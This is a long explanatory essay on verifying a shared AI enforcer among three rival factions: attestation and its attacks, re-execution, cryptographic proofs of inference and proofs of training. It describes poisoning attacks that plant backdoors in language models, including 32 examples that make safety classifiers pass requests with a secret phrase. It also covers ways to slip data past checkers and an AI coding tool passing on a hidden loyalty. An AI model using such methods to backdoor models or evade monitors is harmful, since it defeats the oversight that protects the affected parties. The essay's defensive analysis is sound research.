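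Compiler L doesn't have to be flawless, but it must not contain a trick aimed at compiler K. If each faction brings its own L, it has to trust only that one. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted one. The method only shows that a compiler matches its source, so the factions still have to read that source.

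Another approach is to build software up from a program small enough for an engineer to check by hand. In 2023 the volunteers behind Guix, a version of Linux, announced that they could build its software from a 357-byte program, although much larger ready-made helper programs run the process.

### Trusting the chip maker

All these comparisons assume that the chip's signing key is safe and that the chip maker is honest. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design replaces trust in many parties with trust in one. AMD could certify a key that exists only on an ordinary computer, which could then pose as a sealed AMD machine running the approved enforcer. A government with power over AMD might compel it to do this. Three factions in a small country might accept the risk, but a faction whose main enemy was the United States probably would not, and switching to Intel or Nvidia, also American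 companies, would not help it. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They want researchers to develop openly published, heavily vetted designs for secure start-up and confidential computing for leading AI chips to adopt.

The chip maker also chooses the cryptography. AMD's reports carry ECDSA signatures, which are not designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Even if the factions vote to change their own signature scheme, they cannot change the one in the chip.

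The factions could avoid relying on the chip maker's key by setting up their own root of trust. Simple gatekeeper chips at the entrance to the sealed pod could hash the incoming code and weights and sign the result with keys that the factions installed together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar approach for data centres, using narrow-purpose verification hardware and a separate data centre that all sides have verified. The gatekeepers would show what entered the pod, but not whether the fast chips inside used it faithfully. To check that, the factions would have to rerun some of the enforcer's decisions elsewhere.

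### Attacks on attestation since late 2025

Confidential computing was designed for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. Its makers assume that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically, which is reasonable for a cloud provider with a reputation to protect. But A hosts the enforcer and would gain a great deal from breaking it.

In October 2025 researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that requires physical access to a machine (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They extracted the attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign reports for programs that had no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia report as their own, which made unprotected work appear to be running in protected hardware. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program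 inside a protected virtual machine. Their equipment, mostly second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories but said their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. The companies had responded the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks on machines with an older type of memory. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update can repair the memory encryption in existing chips, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

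Later attacks needed no physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious host full access to the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and lets it forge their reports. According to Tom's Hardware, it worked every time. The following month Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version so that a chip running old, flawed firmware cannot pass for an updated one. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for any version, so C's rule about recent firmware would be worthless on those processors. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

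A forged report could let A copy the enforcer's weights as well as hide a swapped model, because B's and C's devices would accept the report and send their key shares to a computer that A controlled.

The factions can partly address this by accepting reports only from particular chips. Chuang and colleagues say that some operators have begun listing individual processors that they know to be in secure places. The factions could buy the chips together, select them at random, and record each one's identity before A has sole custody of it. A key stolen from any other processor would then be useless. The listed chips would sit inside the sealed pod, so A would have to get through its wall to attack them physically. The factions would still need to stop software attacks, which only require control of the host machine, so no single faction should hold its administrator password. They should also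 avoid any generation of processors whose root secret researchers have extracted.

These measures make forgery harder, but they also change what attestation contributes. Cloud customers use it so that they don't have to trust the data center. The factions already have to guard the machine, so for them attestation is a second check. It still catches many problems, such as a technician loading last month's version by mistake, or tampering by an employee who has a password but not the laboratory equipment needed to forge an attestation.

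### Correct hashes, flawed code

Even a perfect attestation would identify the program without showing that it is sound. Suppose a mistake in the enforcer's code makes it skip the signature check when a request has an unusually long attachment. All three factions read the source and missed the mistake. Their builds and attestation reports all match, but a year later faction A discovers the mistake and exploits it.

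The launch measurement records only what was loaded at startup, so if someone takes over the enforcer while it is running, the chip will keep signing reports with the same correct measurement. Restarting the machine every week would remove an intruder who had altered only its working memory, but by then the intruder might have controlled 700,000 rulings, and could come back through the same flaw.

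AI systems have become good at finding such flaws. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, this one contained no weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

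The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and a set-up error gave the model a head start. A faction with its own model would face no safeguards either, so only the other two conditions suggest that a real attack might be harder. Some evidence also suggests that the hardest targets can still withstand attack. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the top category. However, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in operating systems and browsers by itself.

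The best defence against a tireless attacker is to have none of the flaws it is looking for, which is achievable for small programs. Formal verification means writing down precisely what a program should do and then proving, with a computer checking each step, that the code does exactly that. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart). The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At $200,000 a year, that is $4 million, which a faction with a share of a country's oil could afford. Researchers later proved that seL4's machine code matches its C source, which rules out tampering by a dishonest compiler, and that the kernel keeps one program from reading another's memory.

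To test this protection, engineers in an American military research programme put seL4 in an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers full control of one of the programs running on it. The hackers could crash that program but could not reach the flight controls. A 2026 model might do better than these human hackers, but it could not find a flaw that the proof has excluded. It would have to attack something outside the proof, such as the hardware, the unproved start-up code, a bug in the proof checker, or a specification that permits something its writers never intended. Attacks like TEE.fail fall outside the proof because it assumes that the chip works as its makers describe.

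Researchers have begun to apply formal verification to confidential computing. VeriSMo, which Ziqiao Zhou and colleagues presented in 2024, is a small security module with machine-checked proofs that runs inside AMD's protected virtual machines. AI should make such proofs easier to produce, because a simple program can check them no matter who wrote them. AI progress also makes attacks easier, so the advantage should go to software small enough to verify.

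The Zero Energy network was a company network, with many machines and services that an attacker could reach. An enforcer can be much smaller. It could receive requests in a fixed format through a single cable and allow no remote maintenance. A verified kernel could separate three programs. The first would read the requests, the second would run the model, and the third would apply the coded rules and hold the signing share. The third might be only a few thousand lines long, and the factions could prove it correct too.

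The factions could not prove the software that runs the model correct, because it includes drivers and mathematical libraries with millions of lines of code, and much of the firmware inside the AI chips is secret. They should plan for an attacker who eventually controls this software. The kernel would stop that attacker from reading the signing share or changing how the revenue is divided. However, the attacker could still falsify the hundred or so rulings a day that need judgement, and every attestation report would still be correct.

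## Rechecking decisions on each faction's own machines

Factions B and C can catch a falsified ruling without trusting anything in A's building. In a process called re-execution, each runs the same model on the request the enforcer received, using a computer it bought itself, and compares its answer with the enforcer's. A flaw planted in C's chips would affect only C's check.

An office computer needs only minutes to redo a day's worth of the requests that code settles. The hundred judgement calls need AI chips, but at 1,000 word fragments a ruling and 30 fragments a second, C's copy of the model would be busy for less than an hour a day. However, the comparison is useful only if two untampered machines give the same answer, and by default they often don't.

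### Why honest machines disagree

Language models calculate with rounded numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the result of a long sum still depends on the order of the additions, and an AI chip divides each sum among many parallel threads. The order can change with the version of the math library or with how many requests the chip is handling at once. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if the scores for "pay" and "refuse" are almost equal, it can change which word the model chooses, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

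Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program usually draws each fragment at random using the probabilities the model has calculated. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so two machines with the same seed make the same draws. A must not choose the seed, because it could try a thousand seeds and keep one that produced the ruling it wanted. The factions could instead make the seed by combining numbers that each of them supplies, or avoid random draws by always taking the most probable fragment.

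Deterministic inference removes the remaining variation, so that the same input always gives the same output, bit for bit. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's method, which fixes the chip model, driver and library versions and performs every sum in one agreed order. In 10,000 runs covering 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips, the output hashes matched every time. Earlier mismatches had come from faulty memory, which they fixed by switching on error correction. Their modified routines ran at 95 to 98 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard library. The company is reporting on its own product, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has also published deterministic software for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

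### When the factions buy different chips

When Alves and colleagues compared the H100 with the older A100, none of the hashes matched. The words may often have been the same, but the hashes also covered the model's raw scores, so a difference in the seventh decimal place was enough to change them. Still, requiring an exact match would force all three factions to buy the same chip from the same company, and a faction that distrusts that company would gain little from rechecking decisions on its chips.

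Whole numbers avoid the problem, because they add up to the same total in any order on any chip. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts open language models into versions that use only whole numbers. The conversion loses some accuracy. For one model with 32 billion weights, the new version's first choice of the next text fragment matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. On two newer models, scores on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics stayed within two points of the originals. The gap matters little to the factions, provided that they test and sign the whole-number version.

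Alternatively, the factions could accept small differences. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose giving the checker the random seed, so that he can work out which fragment of text the machine should have drawn. Any other choice is suspicious unless two candidates were nearly tied. MATS, a research training programme, lists a related method that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activity. From two fragments of output, it almost perfectly detects a provider who has secretly switched to a cheaper version of the model that stores each weight in four bits.

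*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a cheat could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each fragment without failing the check. An enforcer that writes 100,000 fragments a day could leak 10,000 bits a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about two million years, but a 256-bit key would leak within three rulings. This is another reason to keep the signing share away from the program that writes the reasoning. Tolerance also lets a cheat choose the outcome when "pay" and "refuse" are nearly tied. The factions can send any such case to the tribunal, since the charter doesn't clearly settle a case that depends on rounding.

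### Checking a machine through glass

Re-execution assumes that C has the weights and a true record of what the enforcer received. But a faction with a lead in AI may refuse to share its weights, and whoever keeps the records could rewrite them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for this situation. It relies on optical splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that send part of the light in a cable down a second fibre. A splitter contains no electronics, so nobody can program it to change or withhold the data. Adapted to an enforcer in A's building, a full check would work like this:

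1. All traffic in and out of the machine passes through one gateway, and inspectors confirm that no other cable exists.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that A could use as a code. Internet messages include fields for arbitrary numbers, so the gateway fills these with random ones. Each side commits to a secret number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, so that 1011 and 0110 give 1101 and neither side can steer the result. The gateway also releases messages on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a signal.
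3. C's own processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to C. A splitter on that line lets A check that the hashes are right and that nothing else is leaving. A also re-times them, so that C's processor can't signal through their timing, and C uses another splitter to check that A hasn't altered them.
4. A keeps the full records, because it will have to produce any that C asks for.
5. C picks some hashes at random, and A must supply the records that match. A can't invent new ones, because C already holds the hashes.
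6. Computers belonging to both sides rerun those cases in a sealed room. The weights can go in, but only a signed verdict comes out, stating whether the result matched.

The paper covers the design of the gateway but not the replay. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends such an isolated room for the replay, with cryptographic proofs as an alternative if they mature. Nobody has built the gateway yet. The gateway paper estimates that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. An enforcer that exchanges short texts needs a much smaller gateway than the data centres that paper covers would. B can attach its own splitter and processor, so A would have to fool both. Splitters can't detect a hidden radio transmitter or signals sent through the power supply, so the factions would still have to guard the building.

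A ruling that never appears has no hash to check, so faction A could stage a crash whenever a payment to faction C falls due. The paper uses a rate of about one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or one every 29 days for 72 chips. At that rate, three crashes would happen by chance in only about one week in 500, so C should keep its own log of failures and of who was waiting for a ruling at the time.

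### How many rulings to check

Suppose the factions decide that the model should read all 100,000 requests a day, and the sealed room can replay 300 of them, chosen at random. If A falsifies 1 per cent of the rulings, the chance that all 300 checks miss the fraud is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The daily total hardly affects this, so 300 checks would work as well for a billion rulings. If A falsifies only one ruling in 1,000, C needs about 3,200 checks to detect it with 96 per cent confidence.

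Sampling is very unlikely to catch a single forgery. If A forges one order in 100,000, the 300 checks have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. If A forged one every day for a year, it would have a one-in-three chance of never being caught. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching one forged order, C would have to replay 95,000 of the day's rulings.

Fines can't close this gap. Alves and colleagues calculate that cheating becomes unprofitable when the deposit a cheat would lose, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain multiplied by the chance of not being caught. With a 0.3 per cent chance of detection, the deposit must be more than 332 times the gain, so deterring a forged payment of 1 million would require a deposit of more than 332 million. No deposit would deter a faction that could use a forged order to seize the capital.

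Random checks therefore suit small payments, where a later deduction can correct an error. The factions should check every military order, dismissal, emergency decree and large payment before it takes effect. Checking 50 such rulings a day would take a faction's copy of the model about half an hour. Faction A could try to avoid these checks by splitting one large payment into a thousand small ones, so the threshold for a large payment should apply to each recipient's daily total.

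### Voting among copies

The simplest way to check a ruling in advance is the 2-of-3 rule, with each faction's machine signing only what its own copy decided. But a dishonest machine can sign different orders with different partners. Suppose faction A wants B and C to fight each other and controls the cables between their machines. While A delays their messages, its machine can sign an order with B's machine for B's brigade to take a bridge, and another with C's machine for C's brigade to take the same bridge. Both orders would then carry the two valid signatures that the rule requires.

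Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. Suppose there are n machines and up to f of them are dishonest. A machine can't wait for more than n − f votes, because the dishonest ones may never answer. But a machine that hasn't answered may be honest but slow, so all f dishonest machines could be among those that did vote. Any two groups of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. To prevent contradictory decisions, at least one of those shared members must be honest, since an honest machine won't vote both ways. So n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one dishonest machine takes four machines in total, with three votes needed for a decision. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that digital signatures can't reduce this number when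 nobody knows how long a message may take.

Three machines are enough if every message is signed and arrives within a known time, say an hour. B and C forward everything A has signed to each other and wait an hour before acting. If A has sent them contradictory orders, each sees both with A's signature, so they cancel both and have proof of the fraud. In general, 2f + 1 machines are enough to tolerate f dishonest ones under these conditions. A could defeat the scheme by cutting the cables for more than an hour, so B and C would want a second route, such as a satellite link, and their machines should stop if both routes fail. An hour's delay is harmless for most payments but could be dangerous for an order to defend a border.

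The factions could instead add a fourth machine, run by the tribunal or a neutral state, and require three signatures out of four. That protects them from one dishonest member without any assumption about timing. C also fears that A and B will collude, and tolerating two dishonest machines would take seven machines in total. As with key shares, extra machines for the same three factions wouldn't help, so C would need four independent outsiders who are willing to run a machine and hard to bribe. Alves and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It settles disputes by a two-thirds vote of a committee and assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the money the committee has pledged. If A and B collude, C has to rely on the vetoes over its own account and over amendments.

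### Identical copies or separate models

If the copies are identical and deterministic, honest machines never disagree, so a single mismatch shows that something has gone wrong. But identical copies make the same mistakes. If the model misreads a clause, all three machines misread it and sign. A hidden loyalty in the agreed weights would also pass every comparison, because every copy would reproduce it. The theory of Byzantine agreement assumes that honest machines decide correctly. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, points out that an honest AI model sometimes gets things wrong, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

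Each faction could instead train its own model. Suppose each model gets 2 per cent of the day's hundred judgement calls wrong, so that a single model would make two bad rulings a day. If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three models would be wrong in only 0.12 per cent of cases, or about once every eight days. But if half of each model's mistakes had a cause that affected all three, the majority would still be wrong about once a day.

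The evidence suggests that models share many mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so models guessing at random among the wrong ones would have matched only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Human programmers also make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three factions that trained their models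 on largely the same public text should expect those models to share many mistakes.

Separate models also make cheating easier to hide. Even if each model independently made mistakes in 2 per cent of cases, one of the three would dissent in about six cases a day, and A could pass off a deliberate false vote as one of these. Each faction would also be tempted to train a model that favours it. The factions can avoid these problems by letting identical copies decide while separately trained models only advise. If C's own model disagrees with a ruling, C can send the case to the tribunal, up to an agreed daily limit. This gives C some protection against bias in the shared model, and no faction's private model can change a ruling by itself.

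### Proofs that need no second run

With a cryptographic proof of inference, C can check a ruling without the weights, AI chips or a sealed room. A publishes a commitment to the agreed weights, a kind of hash that binds A to them. A then runs the model and produces a file showing that those weights, applied to the request, gave the ruling.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking the result takes far fewer steps than calculating it. Multiplying the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose A claims 51 instead of 50. C picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, multiplies the second table's columns by them, and adds across each row to get 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 = 23. Multiplying the first table by these gives 17 + 46 = 63 and 51 + 92 = 143. Doing to A's claimed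 answer what C did to the second table gives 19 + 44 = 63 and 43 + 102 = 145. Because 143 and 145 differ, C knows A's answer is wrong without having multiplied the two tables. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method of multiplying takes a trillion steps and the check about 300 million.

Real proofs extend this idea so that C doesn't need the tables either. A hashes all the intermediate numbers in the calculation, and the random numbers come from those hashes, so A can't know the random numbers until it has committed to the intermediate ones. C then inspects only a few entries. For steps such as rounding, A shows that each result appears in an agreed table. The arithmetic wraps round like the eleven-hour clock, but in Solberg's system the clock has about two billion hours. A cheat could replace a number with another that lands on the same hour, so the proof must also show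 that no number is large enough to wrap. In a zero-knowledge proof, A also mixes in random masks so that the entries C sees reveal nothing about the weights.

Until recently such proofs were too slow for large models. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 fragments from a model with 13 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for any one fragment. A FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as producing the answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Solberg's system, Sable, also appeared in November 2026. On a single chip it proves 4,096 fragments from a 32-billion-weight model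 in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents.

| System | Model | Time on one chip | Hides the weights | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 fragments | Yes | One run of the model |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, about 16 billion used per fragment | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 fragments | Yes | One fragment of output by default |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 fragments | No | Every fragment of the reply |
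| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion | About 570 s for one reply | Yes | Random samples of the work |

Proving the day's hundred judgement calls with Sable would take about two and a half hours on one chip and cost $6.40. If the model read all 100,000 requests, the factions would need about 107 chips and $6,400 a day. C would need 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core to check each proof.

An enforcer needs a proof of every fragment of its reply. By default, FlashProve proves only that the model would choose a particular next fragment after a given text. If the factions checked just the final "pay" or "refuse", A could write slanted reasoning itself and let the real model draw the conclusion. FlashProve can also check every fragment, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about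 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, which would take a little over six months at a hundred proofs a day.

Proofs that take less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that C can check in 12 milliseconds. The proof reveals only the values along a path through the network, so a change elsewhere could go undetected. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves random samples of ordinary inference, without converting it to whole numbers. With the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but someone forging a ruling may need to change only one word.

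The charter is meant to last fifty years, so it also matters whether a future quantum computer could break the proofs. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes, which nobody knows how to break with a quantum computer. FlashProve gives a computer-checked proof that its method is sound, but it only tests the programs that carry out the method, so C should write its own checking program.

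For factions that already share the weights, re-execution takes much less compute than proofs, since each check requires one more run of the model instead of 50 or more. Proofs are worth the extra compute when A won't share its weights, or when the bank, the tribunal or a foreign guarantor needs to check rulings without owning AI chips. A could still withhold a proof, so the bank should treat a ruling without one as invalid.

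## Establishing how the model was trained

None of the checks described so far would detect a hidden preference for A in the agreed weights. C could search the finished model for one, but the search may miss something a trainer planted, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test of a model's answers. C therefore also needs evidence of how the model was trained.

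### Where a trainer could interfere

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the public web. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

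A developer who starts from somebody else's base model inherits whatever is in it, while one who pretrains a new model relies on text by strangers, some of whom may be hostile. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size, although the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training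 text.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes these as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is surely easier than teaching it to rule for A in a crisis, which may take more than a few hundred documents. However, researchers have already used fine-tuning to give small models simple loyalties.

Fine-tuning is a smaller target, and an insider can reach it more easily. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers, which are models that flag dangerous requests, on sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. In each case about 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier ignore dangerous requests containing a secret phrase. On one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, 32 poisoned examples let through 67 of 100 such requests, and 128 let through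 all of them. The poisoned classifiers were hardly worse at catching ordinary attacks, so testers who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved them. The researchers used fixed test sets, and human testers who kept adapting their attacks might have noticed more.

An employee of faction A with access to the enforcer's fine-tuning data could write 32 poisoned examples in an afternoon. Bowers and colleagues think an insider might prefer poisoning the data to tampering with code, because developers often have no standard procedure for reviewing data. The factions should therefore require the same signatures for a new training example as for a new line of code.

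The reward signal is harder to police. If A's engineers supply the grader, it could score doubtful rulings for A slightly higher, and the enforcer would learn to favour A even if its training documents contained nothing suspicious. Each faction could instead supply its own grader, with only the middle score counting. If the graders give an answer 9, 6 and 5, the score is 6, and A gains nothing by raising its 9 to 10. This fails if A and B collude. As a second defence, the factions could replace their names in every practice case with randomly assigned labels, so that a grader can't tell whom a ruling favours. A grader will sometimes still be able to identify a faction from the facts of the case, since only A runs oil terminals.

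The last opening for tampering is the software. AI tools write much of the code that prepares the data and runs the training, and Bowers and colleagues list a misaligned AI as a possible attacker. A coding tool with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the enforcer, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its secret password. The factions can have AI tools from rival makers review one another's code, and freeze the program before the training run.

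### Screening the data

The largest model in the pretraining study was trained on 260 billion fragments, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 fragments each. A faction that read 100,000 of those documents at random would have only a 9 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. People could read a whole fine-tuning set of 33,000 examples in 550 hours, at a minute per example. C would need an AI to read the pretraining text, which would cost $26,000 at ten cents per million fragments.

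C's screeners could read every line of the training data and still miss poisoned examples that look harmless. Researchers have found that a model can pick up a preference, such as one for owls, from training on strings of numbers that have nothing to do with owls. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a related attack that gets past even unrealistically strong dataset defences, can plant backdoors, and works across model families.

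C also cannot neutralise poisoned training data by adding clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, fine-tuned on examples of cheating that all came with one special instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time before training and 6.7 per cent after training on these examples alone. When the cheating examples made up only 20 per cent of the set and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. With the same mixture, the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed at 4.5 per cent, so a tester who never used the special one would have seen almost no sign of the problem. A small image classifier similarly learned its backdoor only after the researchers added clean pictures.

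Screening is still worth doing because it forces an attacker to use the subtler methods, but C should not treat a clean report as proof that the data is safe.

### Training the model together

The factions can at least make sure that nothing enters the model except what all of them have seen. A joint training run would go like this:

1. The factions agree on the training program, and each builds it from source and compares hashes.
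2. Each faction proposes data and screens everything the others propose. Each may strike out documents, up to perhaps 1 per cent of the total, so that A can't remove every newspaper article about its broken promises.
3. They hash the remaining data.
4. As in the gateway scheme, each faction commits to a secret number before anyone reveals theirs. They combine the numbers with the hash of the data to make one seed. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order in which the model reads the data.
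5. The run takes place on jointly guarded machines. After every thousandth of the work, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights and of the other numbers it needs to continue. Every faction immediately receives the checkpoint's hash.
6. When the run ends, the factions draw some of the thousand segments at random. A shared facility loads the checkpoint from before each chosen segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
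7. If everything matches, all three factions sign the hash of the final weights.

The seed needs this much care because it sets the order of the data and the starting weights. An attacker who controls the order can steer the weights using only harmless documents, and one who controls the starting weights can begin close to a model he has already prepared. The last faction to reveal its number could refuse if it disliked the resulting model, but it would have to complete the whole training run to find out, and a one-hour deadline doesn't leave enough time for that.

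Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure for such re-runs "a tall order", partly because nobody wants to bring secret data there. Three factions that already share the data and the weights have an easier task, because they only need the facility to compute correctly, and each can check this by repeating a few segments on its own computers.

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the main training run for its V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs. Repeating 50 of the thousand segments of such a run would add $280,000. The chance of catching an attacker would be 40 per cent if he had altered ten segments and 5 per cent if he had altered only one, which could easily hold 250 documents.

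The factions could repeat the whole training run for another $5.6 million. They have only one model to check, and an oil-producing country can afford to train it twice. Auditors who write about this usually rule out repeating the training, because a government that did so for every developer's models would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

### Proofs about a run that nobody watched

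A joint run is impossible if A has already trained the model or refuses to show the others its data. A would then have to prove after the event how it trained the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem proof-of-training-data and proposed the first set of tests. The trainer hands over a transcript of the data, the training settings and the checkpoints. The checker could repeat the training segment by segment, but Choi and colleagues' tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training itself. Just after a model has trained on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. So the checker takes 1 per cent of the data that the trainer declared for each segment and tests whether the next checkpoint predicts it unusually well.

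In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, the method exposed a transcript spliced together from two different runs, checkpoints the trainer had invented, and data the trainer had declared but never used. Undeclared data is harder to detect, since the checker can't test documents it doesn't know exist. Extra data moves the weights further than it should, so the checker can pick out suspicious segments and repeat them. But the smallest undeclared addition in the experiments was 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million fragments, while the 250 poisoned documents in Souly's study came to only 420,000 fragments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions or planted backdoors.

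Their method also has to deal with the possibility that different genuine-looking transcripts lead to the same weights. For example, A could start a model with a single weight at 2 and train it on two poisoned documents, which raise the weight by 3 and then by 1, to 6. A then claims that the weight started at 5 and that one clean document raised it by 1. C repeats the claimed training, finds every step correct and also gets 6, although that training never happened.

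For real models, Choi and colleagues block this by calculating the seed from a hash of the data, and the joint run does the same for that reason. If A swaps one document for another, the starting weights and the order of the data change completely, and A has to search for another history that ends at the same weights. The researchers argue, without proof, that such a search would be hopeless. The defence also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model writes that data during training and nobody can hash it in advance. This is a serious gap for an enforcer, which would probably acquire much of its judgement through reinforcement learning. In a joint run the factions receive the hashes as the run proceeds, so nobody has time to invent a second history.

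*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check a trainer's account of a private run against what happened. The verifier obtains snapshots of part of the weights taken during the run, and the trainer must later produce a training transcript that leads to each snapshot. The trainer would be reluctant to reveal its data and weights, so the check would have to work without the verifier seeing them directly.

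*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scheme for a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune an open model. It relies on gradients, which list how much and in which direction the training program will adjust every weight at each step. Because of rounding, two honest runs on different chips give slightly different gradients. The customer therefore first runs the same training briefly on several kinds of chip and sets a boundary based on how far the honest gradients differ. The company then trains the model and publishes a commitment to its checkpoints. A random draw, held only after the commitment is published, decides which parts of the training a committee will repeat. If any gradient falls outside the boundary, the company loses its deposit.

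No attack on OVIG succeeded in the tests, including one by an attacker who knew the boundary and tried to stay inside it. That attack got past the 2023 method in at least one setting. OVIG increased the computation required by 14.3 per cent and wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time when the training set-up stayed the same.

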